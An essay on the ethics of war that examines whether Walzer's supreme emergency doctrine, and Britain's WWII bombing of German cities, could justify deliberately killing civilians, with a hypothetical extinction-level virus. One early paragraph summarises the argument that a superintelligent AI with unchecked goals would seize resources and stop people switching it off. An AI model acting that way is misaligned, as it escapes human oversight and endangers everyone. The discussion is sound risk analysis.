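# Supreme emergency and human extinction: can a threat to everyone justify breaking moral limits on force?

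## Moral limits on force and the idea of an exception

Supreme emergency is the doctrine in the ethics of war that a community facing an imminent and monstrous catastrophe may do what morality otherwise forbids, even deliberately kill civilians. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the doctrine its best-known form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities, and the catastrophe he had in mind was a Nazi victory in Europe. Whether the doctrine could also cover a threat to the whole human species is a further question.

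Suppose a government learns that a laboratory abroad is about to release an engineered virus, and its scientists are convinced that the virus will kill every human being. Negotiation has failed, and the laboratory is too deep underground for any bomb to reach. But the staff have families in a nearby town, and the government's advisers believe the staff will give up the work if aircraft bomb the town and kill four hundred people there. None of the four hundred helped make the virus, and many are children. May the government kill them if it believes that everyone will otherwise die?

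This question now arises about artificial intelligence. Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, could end humanity. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can neither choose a system's goals precisely nor check them reliably. A system with almost any goal would have a use for energy and materials that people also need, and a reason to keep people from switching it off. People could not stop such a system if it were far more capable than they are. These researchers therefore think the extinction risk from AI (the probability that it ends the human species) is high. Some of them want governments to ban superintelligence worldwide and to back the ban with military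 force.

### The rules of just war theory

Philosophers usually approach such cases through just war theory, which holds that war can be right, but only for certain causes and within certain limits. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, places the theory between two simpler positions. Some realists deny that morality applies in war at all, while pacifists hold that it always applies and could never permit anything as horrible as war. Just war theory has two sets of rules, *jus ad bellum* on when a state may start a war and *jus in bello* on how it may fight one.

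For starting a war, Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *Ethics of War Pt II*, give the six conditions that appear on most lists:

- Just cause: the war answers a wrong of the right kind. Traditional theorists recognise an attack on the state or its ally, and crimes inside another country so grave that outsiders may step in to stop them.
- Legitimate authority: the body that goes to war has the standing to do so, which in practice has nearly always meant a state.
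- Right intention: that body really is pursuing the just cause and is not using it as cover for something else.
- Reasonable prospect of success.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves outweighs the harm it does.
- Last resort: no less harmful course would achieve the same end. Philosophers also call this condition necessity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, a survey of the field, contains an argument against treating the tests for a just war as a checklist. On this argument, only proportionality and necessity are indispensable, because a war that fails the other tests might still be the least awful thing a state can do. For example, a people with almost no hope of winning may be right to fight if every alternative is worse.

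Force must be both proportionate and necessary. Proportionality compares the harm of acting with the harm of doing nothing, while necessity compares it with the harm of every other available option. If a man is about to murder a woman, killing him is proportionate, but if she could stop him by knocking him out, killing him is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Leaders must judge both before they know the outcome, so they have to weigh each possible harm by its probability.

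The last resort condition does not require a state to have tried everything else before going to war. Suppose sanctions would do less harm than war but would also be less likely to work. The state must choose sanctions if they reduce expected harm enough to justify the lower chance of success. In an ordinary dispute, they often will. When failure means the end of humanity, even a small drop in the chance of success matters a great deal, so a government that believes humanity's survival is at stake will find the condition much easier to meet.

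The usual principles on how to fight are discrimination and proportionality. Discrimination requires soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to aim only at the former. Supreme emergency is an exception to this principle. Proportionality appears again in a narrower role, requiring that the civilian harm an attack causes as a side effect not be excessive for the military advantage it brings. Some lists add necessity here too, as a duty to use the least harmful means that will achieve the military aim.

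### Civilian immunity and liability

The principle of discrimination centres on civilian immunity, the rule that no one may ever deliberately attack people who take no part in the fighting. International law contains the same rule. Lazar cites the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which says that the parties to a conflict "shall direct their operations only against military objectives".

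Walzer uses individual rights to explain why a soldier may kill an enemy conscript but not the baker who feeds him. Everyone starts with a right not to be killed. Soldiers lose it by fighting, because they have let themselves become dangerous to others, and everyone else keeps it. The technical term for the soldier's position is liability. A person is liable to attack when they have lost their right against it through something they did or are responsible for, so the attack does not wrong them.

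Walzer's critics, led by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, accept the framework but reject his account of how people lose the right not to be killed. They argue that being dangerous is not enough. The Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy were dangerous to the Germans defending the beaches, but it is hard to believe that they forfeited this right by fighting against genocide. McMahan and others therefore tie liability to responsibility for a *wrongful* threat. This explains why the Allied soldiers were not liable, but it makes civilian immunity harder to defend, because civilians pay taxes, vote, and in some industrial countries make up a large war workforce (as much as a quarter of the population, by one estimate that Lazar cites). If a little responsibility is enough for liability, many civilians become legitimate targets. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many reluctant or ineffective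 soldiers are no longer legitimate targets, and almost no war is permissible. The dispute affects whether munitions workers and the laboratory's staff are liable, but the children in the town are not liable on either view.

Anyone who wants to defend killing them needs a different kind of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) compares two cases. In the first, a jealous man is trying to murder his rival, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The attacker is liable, so he has no complaint if he is killed and no claim to compensation if he survives. In the second, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. If the engineer may still turn the trolley, it is because saving the five outweighs that right,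 which philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. Because the workman keeps his right, the good achieved must be much greater than the harm. Only a lesser-evil justification could cover killing the four hundred, and supreme emergency is a justification of this kind on the largest scale.

### Deaths that are intended and deaths that are foreseen

Armies kill civilians in nearly every war, often without aiming at them, so a rule against causing any civilian death would amount to pacifism. Just war theorists avoid that result with the doctrine of double effect, which originates in Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Under this doctrine, an agent may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally.

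Changing the virus case slightly shows the contrast. Suppose that bombs can now reach the laboratory, and that the same four hundred people live directly above it. The government bombs the laboratory, knowing that the blast will kill them all. The same people die as in the raid on the town. But that raid depended on their deaths and would have been pointless if the town had been empty, whereas the government would have been glad to find the houses above the laboratory empty.

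The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions of the four conditions Catholic moralists set for permitting harmful side effects. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for acting must be grave enough to justify accepting the harm. Walzer adds that those who cause the harm must try to reduce it, even if that means accepting some risk or loss themselves, so the government would have to warn the residents if it could do so without losing the target. The raid on the laboratory can meet all these requirements, but the raid on the town fails the third condition because the killing is the means to the good effect.

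Double effect permits an unintended harm only if there is a strong enough reason for causing it, though people sometimes take it to permit any harm one does not want. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a fatal dose of morphine could truthfully say the aim was to relieve pain, but the act would still be indefensible because relieving that pain is far too weak a reason to cause the patient's death.

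The distinction between means and side effect may not be clear enough to justify relying on it so heavily. A defender of the raid on the town could say that the government wanted only the staff's despair and sincerely regretted the deaths that produced it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement. The raid on the town meets that description even if its planners regretted the deaths. Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so some judgements about intention may depend on the moral verdict they are supposed to support.

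The survey of war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that intended killing is worse than unintended killing, other things equal, but not by enough to explain why the first is almost totally banned and the second broadly permitted. This seems right. The sharp distinction persists partly because soldiers need a rule they can apply under fire.

Even so, the distinction between killing as a means and killing as a side effect determines when a government needs an exception. A government that kills four hundred people as a side effect of saving the species can appeal to proportionality, which is part of the ordinary rules. But if it kills them as a means, it violates civilian immunity, and proportionality can't justify that unless the rule has an exception.

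### Outcomes and constraints

Consequentialists, by contrast, hold that an act is right if it brings about the best available outcome. They need no special permission to break the rule on civilians, because on their view such rules have no authority of their own. If the facts are as the government believes and nothing less harmful would work, they would find it easy to judge that killing four hundred people is better than losing more than eight billion, though terrible to do. Some consequentialists do recommend strict rules for armies, but only because they expect such rules to produce better results, since leaders and soldiers are bad at judging their own cause and would abuse any discretion.

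The usual objection is that consequentialists permit too much. In a standard example, five people will die unless they get new organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy sixth person and taking that person's organs. If there are no other consequences, a consequentialist must tell the surgeon to go ahead. By the same reasoning, a government should kill the four hundred to save four hundred and one.

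Most people recoil from this, and the idea of a moral constraint helps explain why. A moral constraint is a rule against doing something to a person, such as killing an innocent, that holds even when breaking it would have better results. Deontologists, the philosophers who believe in such rules, disagree about how strict the rules are. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that some treat constraints as absolute while others allow breaking them, especially when nothing else would avoid catastrophe.

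A moral constraint against killing the innocent forbids killing one person even to stop someone else from murdering five. A person who cares about the wrong of murder must therefore let more murders happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) treats this as perhaps the most prominent difficulty for deontology. One reply is that each murder wrongs a particular person, and nobody suffers all five wrongs. But if wrongs and harms do not add up across people, it is hard to explain why anyone should turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, or why the death of billions should trouble a deontologist more than the death of four hundred.

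### Three answers to the extreme case

Someone who accepts constraints can say that the rule always holds. Immanuel Kant endorsed the old maxim that justice should be done though the world perish. The second half of the maxim literally describes the virus case, though in most arguments it is rhetorical exaggeration. On this view, the government does no wrong by sparing the town, even though everyone then dies, including the people it spared.

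Another view, threshold deontology, is that the rule applies unless following it would have extremely bad consequences. Its defenders can oppose killing four hundred people to save four hundred and one, or even a thousand, and still permit the raid on the town when all of humanity is at stake.

Another possibility is that the raid is wrong but those who order it deserve less than full blame. This relies on a distinction from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Austin's example is someone who drops a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, since dropping the tray was a sensible way to head off the storm. "There was a wasp" is an excuse.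 A minister who justifies the raid on the town claims that it was right in the circumstances. A minister who offers an excuse concedes that it was wrong and points to the terror of the moment, the few hours available to decide, and the unanimous advice.

The choice between justification and excuse matters in practice because a government can write a justification into its plans years ahead, train pilots for the mission and ask allies to help, while an excuse only affects how harshly others should judge it afterwards. Walzer wanted something in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces how he came to treat supreme emergency as a case of dirty hands, in which a leader who orders the killing does what the office requires, but does wrong in doing it and remains guilty afterwards.

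## Churchill's case for bombing German cities

Walzer borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it in December 1939 when arguing that Britain should lay mines to disrupt Germany's supply of iron ore. Churchill was then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy. German industry depended on ore from northern Sweden. Each winter, ice closed the Baltic port of Lulea, so ships bound for Germany loaded the ore at Narvik in Norway and carried it south through Norwegian territorial waters. Norway was neutral, so the navy could not lawfully attack the ships there. Churchill wanted small minefields to force them onto the high seas, where Britain could seize German vessels and control the cargoes of neutral ones.

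In *The Gathering Storm*, Churchill (1948) printed his note of 16 December proposing this plan to the War Cabinet. The Churchill Archives Centre (1939) holds a copy with the Cabinet number WP(39)162. Churchill admitted that the mines would break international law. But he argued that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law and protect small countries, and that its defeat would be fatal to the independence of every small country in Europe. He concluded that Britain had a right, and even a duty, to set aside for a time some of the laws it was defending. He wrote that "the letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" the people responsible for protecting and enforcing it.

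Churchill was proposing a small breach of the law. He called the operation "simple and bloodless" and expected neutral countries to forgive a technical offence "so long as it is unaccompanied by inhumanity of any kind". He concluded that "Humanity, rather than legality, must be our guide", a standard that a plan to kill civilians on purpose would have failed.

The danger was also smaller, since France was undefeated and the Western Front was quiet. On Christmas Day, nine days after invoking a supreme emergency, Churchill told the head of the navy that Britain's position compared "very favourably" with its position in 1914. The Cabinet had discussed his note on 22 December and declined to act. It agreed to the mining only in April 1940, which Churchill thought was too late.

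In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer rejects the plan as an example of what he calls the sliding scale, the idea that the more just a side's cause is, the more rules it may break. On his view, Norway had a right to stay out of the war however good Britain's cause was, and only an extreme emergency, which Britain did not yet face in 1939, could override that right.

### From factories to morale

By the summer of 1940 the danger was far greater. Germany had overrun Norway, Denmark, the Low Countries and France, the United States was neutral, and the Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler. On 8 July Churchill, now prime minister, wrote to Lord Beaverbrook, his Minister of Aircraft Production, about how Britain could still win. He argued that Britain had no army on the Continent that could beat the Germans, and that the naval blockade no longer worked because Germany could draw on the resources of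 other continents. In his view, if Hitler failed to invade Britain, he would turn east, where Britain had nothing to stop him. That left "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" on Germany itself.

Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert reports in *Churchill and Bombing Policy* (2005) that Arthur Harris, who later ran the bombing campaign, called this letter "the origin of the idea of bombing the enemy out of the war". Churchill repeated the argument in a memorandum on munitions to the Cabinet on 3 September. He wrote that fighters would save Britain, but "the Bombers alone provide the means of victory". Their job was to pulverise the industry and science on which the German war effort and economy depended.

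Neither document told the Royal Air Force (RAF) to aim at civilians, and its orders at the time forbade that. Wang (2026), in *Understanding Optimism*, a history thesis on the early bombing, traces how the orders changed:

- Early in the war, crews could attack only purely military objects such as warships and army camps. Even factories were off limits.
- A policy revised at the end of May 1940 added factories and accepted some civilian deaths nearby. Crews who could not identify their target had to bring their bombs home.
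- After the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities, began in September 1940, crews who missed their first target could bomb a second one.
- In July 1941 a new directive sent the bombers against railway centres in the Ruhr and Rhineland. Planners liked these targets partly because workers' housing stood all around them, so a bomb that missed the railway would still hit something. The directive also listed "destroying the morale of civilian population as a whole" as a goal.
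- On 14 February 1942 another directive made the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, the main object of the campaign. The next day Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, wrote that the aiming points should be built-up areas rather than dockyards or factories.

In October 1940 Churchill asked for a second-line force, perhaps using crews from training schools, to drop bombs from a safe height on "the nearest large built-up areas of Germany". He noted that these areas contained plenty of military targets and admitted that the crews would not be especially accurate.

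The case for all this rests on three premises:

1. Britain is close to defeat.
2. Defeat would mean Nazi rule.
3. Only bombers can strike back at Germany.

The argument also needs a fourth premise, that bombing the places where civilians live would help to prevent the defeat. Its defenders often leave this unstated, but if the bombing would not help, it would not defend anyone, even as a last resort. Churchill's documents do not quite supply this premise. In them he argues that bombers could eventually win the war, which is a separate question from whether they could keep Britain from losing it in the meantime.

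### How close defeat was

Britain's military leaders took the first premise seriously. In September 1940 the Chiefs of Staff thought on the whole that a German invasion was imminent. Barges filled the Channel ports, and British reports described German troops practising on them every night. Churchill was more sceptical, and in his memorandum of 3 September he called invasion a permanent threat but "unlikely to materialise as long as strong forces stand in this island". The memorandum is the best statement of the case for the bombers, but it also contains evidence against the claim that Britain was about to fall.

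The air battle supports his judgement. According to figures Wang takes from the historian Richard Overy, Britain's serviceable fighters rose from 644 to 746 between the start of July and the end of August 1940, while German strength fell from 725 to 438. But leaders have to act on what they know. Nobody in London could see the German figures, and it was reasonable that summer to fear the worst.

Britain could also have lost without being invaded. It imported much of its food and all its oil by sea, and German submarines were sinking the ships. In August 1940 Churchill complained about reports of shipping losses of more than forty thousand tons in a single day. The first premise is easier to defend if it means that Britain might have starved or run out of fuel by 1942 than if it means that German troops were about to land. But a slower danger leaves more time to try other measures.

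In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, the international relations scholar Alex Bellamy argues that Britain did not stand alone in 1940, because Australia, Canada, India and other parts of the Commonwealth were sending help. He also says that Germany never massed an army to invade, which seems too strong given the barges and rehearsals. His claim that Britain was saved because the Luftwaffe, the German air force, failed to win control of the sky is better supported. British bombers also helped defend against invasion, but by attacking the ports where the barges lay. Those were military targets, and even there Churchill complained that photographs showed row after row of barges intact.

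The second premise, that defeat means Nazi rule, is the most secure of the three, but it needs some qualification. Hitler at first hoped to leave the British Empire in place if it let him conquer the east, and in the summer of 1940 he offered peace. A British government that accepted might have avoided occupation, at least for a while, but the rest of Europe would not have. A settlement would have left Germany with no enemy in the west while it fought the Soviet Union and murdered Europe's Jews. The premise was therefore plainly true of the Continent and probably true of Britain in the long run, since Hitler was unlikely to keep his promises.

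The danger then shrank in stages. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and now faced a very large army on land, so one of the main steps in the argument of Churchill's letter to Beaverbrook no longer held. The United States entered the war in December 1941. Neither event made the outcome certain. Gilbert describes the fear in London and Washington throughout 1942 that Germany would overwhelm the Soviet Union and then turn on Britain with the oil of the Caucasus and the raw materials of Ukraine. A defender of the bombing can therefore argue that the emergency lasted through most of 1942, but it is hard to argue that it lasted past the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943.

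### What the bombers could hit

The third premise is true if it means only that Britain had no other way to reach Germany than by bomber. Britain could fight in Egypt and at sea, but for years only bombers could damage industry inside Germany. Reaching Germany was of little use, however, if the crews could not find their targets.

In the first big raid on the Ruhr, on the night of 15 May 1940, only 24 of 96 aircraft claimed to have found their targets, an early sign that crews would struggle to do so. German fighters shot down too many bombers in daylight, so the crews flew at night, without radar or radio aids, and steered by the stars when they could see them. For over a year the RAF judged its success mainly by the crews' own reports.

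In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, checked these claims against 633 photographs that bombers had taken on a hundred raids in June and July. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle of more than seventy-five square miles. By this standard, a bomb meant for the Houses of Parliament would have been a hit if it landed in Streatham. These are the results for aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target:

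| Conditions | Aircraft within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All raids | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft that set out did not claim to have attacked, so the success rate among all that set out was closer to one in five. Postwar studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

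The Butt Report helps to explain why the RAF turned to cities, since a crew that could not find an oil refinery might still find Cologne. If the only alternative was not to bomb Germany at all, the third premise seems to support bombing cities. But the report also makes the fourth premise much harder to believe. A force this small and inaccurate could not have done enough damage to a city, let alone a country, to change the outcome of the war in 1940 or 1941. Wang cites the economic historian Adam Tooze, who found that the Germans could counter British bombing with remarkable ease until early 1943.

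Wang argues that the early optimism was not irrational, given how little anyone knew about air war. That is a fair defence of the decisions made before August 1941, but not of the directive of February 1942, which came six months after the Butt Report and two months after the United States entered the war. Churchill had told Portal that the report was "a very serious paper". In January 1942 he told the Defence Committee that he was sceptical of calculations showing that bombing would win the war, and in March he described the bombing of Germany as "not decisive, but better than doing nothing". That may be enough to justify bombing a tank factory, but it falls far short of justifying attacks aimed at people's homes.

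The British also had evidence from home about how bombing affects morale. The Luftwaffe bombed London on 56 of 57 consecutive nights in the autumn of 1940. Londoners suffered terribly, but Britain went on fighting. British planners learned from the Blitz how efficiently fire destroys a city, yet they expected German civilians to lose their morale under bombing that British civilians had withstood.

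Bellamy notes that German production in July 1944 was more than three times its level in February 1942, the month of the morale directive. Bombing therefore did not stop the German war economy, but output might have grown faster without it. By Gilbert's account, though, British raids were keeping half of Germany's fighters away from the Eastern Front by June 1942, and the Ruhr raids of 1943 tied down 100,000 men on repairs. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, said later that six more attacks like the one on Hamburg in July 1943 would have broken war production.

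Bomber Command's defenders are right that these military benefits were real, but nearly all of them came after the worst of the danger. In 1940, when Britain most needed help, its bombers could do very little damage to Germany. By the time they could destroy whole cities, Britain had two powerful allies.

One possible exception is the raids on Berlin in August 1940. German bombs fell on central London on 24 August, apparently by mistake, and Churchill ordered an attack on Berlin the next night. The damage was trivial, and a second raid killed ten people. Hitler then announced that his air force would concentrate on British cities, and this shift gave the RAF's fighter bases time to recover. If the Berlin raids caused it, they may have done more for Britain's survival than any other bombing of the war. But the crews had orders to hit military targets, and nobody in London planned the result.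 Wang thinks Hitler would have attacked the cities anyway once he failed to destroy the RAF.

### The choices made before the war

Bellamy charges that Walzer's exception contradicts Walzer's own theory of rights. He also objects, more generally, that the "fateful choice" between bombing cities and accepting defeat was a product of earlier planning. If Britain had few alternatives in 1940, that was because the RAF had spent twenty years preparing for this kind of war and neglecting others.

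Bellamy has good evidence that the idea was old. In 1918 Frederick Sykes, then Chief of the Air Staff, wrote that bombing densely populated industrial centres "would go far to destroy the morale of the operatives". Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the RAF after the First World War, said that the army's aim was to defeat the enemy's army, while "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". A staff college manual of 1922 taught the value of attacking a population's will. Trenchard admitted that he was not sure it would work. None of these men called for demolishing whole cities, as Bellamy acknowledges, but all of them valued the fear that bombing would cause.

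Churchill's own record fits this pattern, since he was attracted to bombing cities long before there was a supreme emergency to justify it. Gilbert quotes a letter of August 1918 in which Churchill, then Minister of Munitions, urged his French counterpart to attack German morale from the air and "to harry his hungry and dispirited cities without pause or stay". Britain was not facing conquest at the time.

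Bellamy finds an alternative in the ideas of John Slessor, an RAF officer who lectured at the Army Staff College between 1931 and 1934. Slessor argued that aircraft should work with the army toward the same objective, both by supporting friendly troops directly and by attacking supply lines, transport and headquarters to cut off the enemy's forces in the field. American aircraft used this approach to great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy argues that if Slessor had been in charge instead of Trenchard, the government would have had more options in 1940, many of which would not have involved attacking civilians.

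A defender of the bombing has at least two replies. One is that a government has to fight with the air force it has. If a ship's owner was too stingy to buy enough lifeboats, the owner is to blame, but the captain of the sinking ship still faces an emergency, and the owner's fault doesn't settle what the captain should do. Similarly, Trenchard's mistakes may make the RAF's leaders responsible for the lack of options, but the options were still scarce.

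The other reply is that Slessor's method needed an army to support, and Britain had no army fighting in France after the evacuation from Dunkirk in June 1940. Cutting German supply lines made sense in 1944 because the Allies were about to land and the Germans would have to rush troops to meet them. In the autumn of 1940 the German army had nobody to fight, so the same attacks would only have inconvenienced it. The method also harmed civilians, though as a side effect. By Gilbert's figures, the railway bombing before Normandy killed more than 4,000 French civilians.

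Both replies seem right, but there were alternatives besides Slessor's plan. Bombers could attack invasion ports, submarine yards and shipping, and Bomber Command did switch its main effort to the Battle of the Atlantic for much of the spring of 1941. These targets directly affected Germany's ability to invade or starve Britain, and aircraft sent to bomb residential districts were unavailable to attack them.

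This is close to Bellamy's strategic objection. He draws on Antoine-Henri Jomini, a nineteenth-century Swiss theorist whose principles still guide military planning. Jomini told commanders to take the initiative, strike where the enemy is weak and success would matter most, concentrate their forces on a single target, and follow up a victory before the enemy can recover. Bombing cities does none of these things well. It leaves the enemy's army free to move, its effects are slow and indirect, it separates the air force from the army and navy, and the enemy can rebuild factories or move them. A country in a supreme emergency has no firepower to spare, so it has the strongest reason not to use it on cities.

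Bellamy goes too far when he concludes that there are *always* better alternatives. Strategic principles are generalisations, and one case cannot prove that no government will ever face the choice Walzer describes. The British case does show how easily leaders can mistake a familiar plan for their only option.

### The deaths after the danger had passed

Overy, in *The Bombing War* (2013), estimates that British and American bombing killed about 353,000 civilians in Germany. Older estimates run to half a million or more. Very few of these people died while Britain was fighting without a major ally. On Wang's figures, Bomber Command dropped about 53,000 tons of bombs between the start of the war and the directive of February 1942, less than 6 per cent of the roughly 955,000 tons it dropped in the whole war. The early bombs also killed fewer people per ton because so many landed in fields.

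The death tolls of single raids show how the campaign changed:

| Raid | Civilians killed (approximate) | State of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, August 1940 | 10 | Britain has no major ally |
| Lübeck, March 1942 | 300 | The USSR and US are in the war |
| Cologne, May 1942 | 490 | Germany is advancing in the east |
| Hamburg, July 1943 | 37,000 | Germany has lost at Stalingrad |
| Dresden, February 1945 | 25,000 | Soviet troops are near Berlin |

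Hamburg and Dresden alone account for more than a sixth of the deaths in Overy's total. Even if we generously extend the emergency to the end of 1942, the great majority of the victims died after it ended.

Dresden is the hardest case to defend. British and American aircraft attacked it on 13 and 14 February 1945, less than three months before Germany surrendered. Gilbert traces the raid to a Soviet request for help in stopping German troops on their way to the front near Breslau, so it had a military purpose. But Britain was clearly no longer in danger of defeat. On 28 March Churchill wrote in a minute that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". The Air Staff objected, and he replaced the minute with a milder one. Churchill had asked for an exterminating attack in 1940, but his first minute described the policy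 much as its critics did.

The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *Among the Dead Cities* (2006), condemns area bombing as a whole. He tests it mainly against the July 1943 attack on Hamburg, which is easier to defend than Dresden because the war was not yet won. He concludes that area bombing was neither necessary nor proportionate, and that attacks on fuel and transport would have done more to defeat Germany. He accepts that the Allied cause was just and does not equate the bombing with Nazi crimes, but still judges it a serious moral wrong. Walzer also condemns the later raids. He defends only the early ones, carried out when Britain was in the most danger and its bombers were least effective.

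## Walzer's definition of supreme emergency

Walzer defends the early raids as an exception within a theory that otherwise forbids killing civilians on purpose. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) introduces this exception with the story of a Chinese battle in 638 BC. The Duke of Sung would not attack an enemy army while it crossed a river, because he thought it dishonourable to strike soldiers who had not yet formed their lines. He waited until they were ready, and they routed his army. Mao Zedong later dismissed this as "asinine ethics". Walzer accepts that a nobleman's honour counts for little in a war worth winning. But civilian immunity protects people's lives, and he thinks even a very good cause does not take away their right to life.

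Walzer sees four ways to handle a conflict between winning a just war and fighting it by the rules. A leader can ignore the rules whenever they get in the way, as Mao recommended, bend them further the more just the cause is (the "sliding scale"), or keep them whatever happens. Walzer chooses the fourth, which is to keep them until a catastrophe is imminent and only then break them. His maxim is "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall".

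The sliding scale and Walzer's exception can lead to the same air raid. On the sliding scale, the victims' rights are weaker the better the attackers' cause, whereas Walzer thinks those rights are as strong as ever and the leader who orders the raid violates them. Walzer tests this by imagining that the war against Hitler had required the deliberate bombing of residential districts in French cities. Most people would find that order harder to give than an order to bomb German cities, since Britain was fighting partly for the French. But French and German civilians have the same immunity, so anyone who is less troubled by killing the Germans is using the sliding scale.

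### The four conditions

Walzer names two criteria for a supreme emergency: how close the danger is and what kind of danger it is. His discussion adds two limits on the response. Together they give four conditions for deliberately attacking civilians:

1. The danger is imminent.
2. The danger is "of an unusual and horrifying kind".
3. No other means will avert it.
4. The attack will not bring about a worse disaster.

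Walzer never says how soon a catastrophe must be to count as imminent. It can't mean within hours or days, because his own example lasted two years. He seems to mean that the enemy is winning and that the catastrophe will follow before long unless something changes. This is still stricter than his test for striking first in an ordinary war, which requires only a "sufficient threat". That means that the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk. He uses that test to defend Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, even though he thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting. Supreme emergency needs the stricter test because it is used to justify killing civilians, while a state that strikes first must still aim only at military targets.

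The second condition excludes most defeats. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin doubted that any treaty would stop countries from bombing cities, because a man with his back to the wall who is about to be killed will use any weapon he has. Walzer replies that people sometimes accept death rather than kill an innocent person, and that we often think they have a duty to. He adds that leaders say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, whether they could lose a border province or millions of lives, so Baldwin's argument would cover almost any losing country. Walzer requires a danger on the scale of Nazism, whose victory he considers too terrible to measure.

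Ordinary military necessity is not enough either. Every battle is desperate for somebody in it, and commanders often say that they must break a rule to save their men or take a position. But the rules of war already allow for the desperation of combat, since they permit soldiers to kill one another and to carry out attacks that kill civilians as a side effect. The same desperation cannot also justify a further exception.

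The third condition forbids attacking civilians, even when the danger is horrifying and imminent, while the country has another way to fight and win or a reasonable chance of finding one. The fourth comes from Walzer's remark that the only restraints left in an emergency are "those of usefulness and proportionality". Usefulness rules out any attack that would not help, and the British case looked weakest on this point. Proportionality restrains a leader much less, because if a Nazi victory is an immeasurable evil, hardly any number of deaths could outweigh it.

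Leaders can't be certain that all this holds. Walzer calls the decision a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He declines to put numbers on the probabilities, but he thinks the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. A leader must study the facts, take the best advice, look for alternatives, and make sure not to exaggerate the danger out of panic or self-interest. If there still seems to be no other way, Walzer says the leader must act, even though the crime may turn out to have been unnecessary.

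### Britain between 1940 and 1942

Walzer dates Britain's supreme emergency "from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942", a period that begins with the defeat of France. Commentators have dated it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands suggests that he gives no date and that he means roughly the period up to the end of 1941. The philosopher Igor Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, places Britain's predicament in early 1942.

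In July 1942, Churchill recalled that when Britain was fighting alone, it had said it would win by shattering Germany with bombing. Soviet resistance and American help had since opened up other possibilities. Churchill still wanted to go on bombing cities, but Walzer thinks he should have stopped.

By July 1942 Britain had other ways to win, so the third condition no longer held, even though Nazism was as horrifying as it had been in 1940 and German armies were still advancing in the east. By that reasoning, the emergency probably ended sooner, because by the end of 1941 the Soviet Union had stopped the Germans outside Moscow and the United States had entered the war. The date matters because Walzer's period includes the February 1942 directive against civilian morale and the raids on Lübeck and Cologne that followed.

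Walzer's verdict is conditional even for 1940. He asks readers to *suppose* that Germany would have been much less likely to lose without attacks on its cities, and he admits that he has no clear idea what the probabilities were. The Butt Report makes the supposition hard to accept. If the supposition is false, the raids were not useful enough to meet Walzer's conditions and his main example fails, though the conditions could still be right.

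Walzer also rejects some reasons for the bombing that were popular at the time, such as reprisal and revenge. Churchill assumed that Londoners wanted the Germans to suffer as they had. In a 1941 opinion poll, only 45 per cent of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three quarters in Cumberland, Westmorland and the North Riding of Yorkshire, which German bombers had barely touched.

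After the summer of 1942, defenders of the bombing argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer thinks this would not justify the bombing even if it were true. He makes up a figure, 278,966 dead civilians, to show how strange it is to kill that many people to spare an unknown but probably larger number. Once a country no longer faces disastrous defeat, he says, its leaders should respect the rights of civilians and not start weighing lives lost against lives saved. This rules out the attacks on Hamburg in 1943 and Dresden in 1945.

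### Hiroshima

President Truman's advisers defended the atomic bomb in the same way, with larger numbers. In the summer of 1945 they thought the war might last until late 1946 and cause as many as a million more American casualties. The battle for Okinawa had just caused nearly 80,000, and almost all of the 120,000 Japanese defenders had died. American bombers were already burning Japanese cities, and a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed about 100,000 people. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that no one in his position could have failed to use a weapon that might save so many lives.

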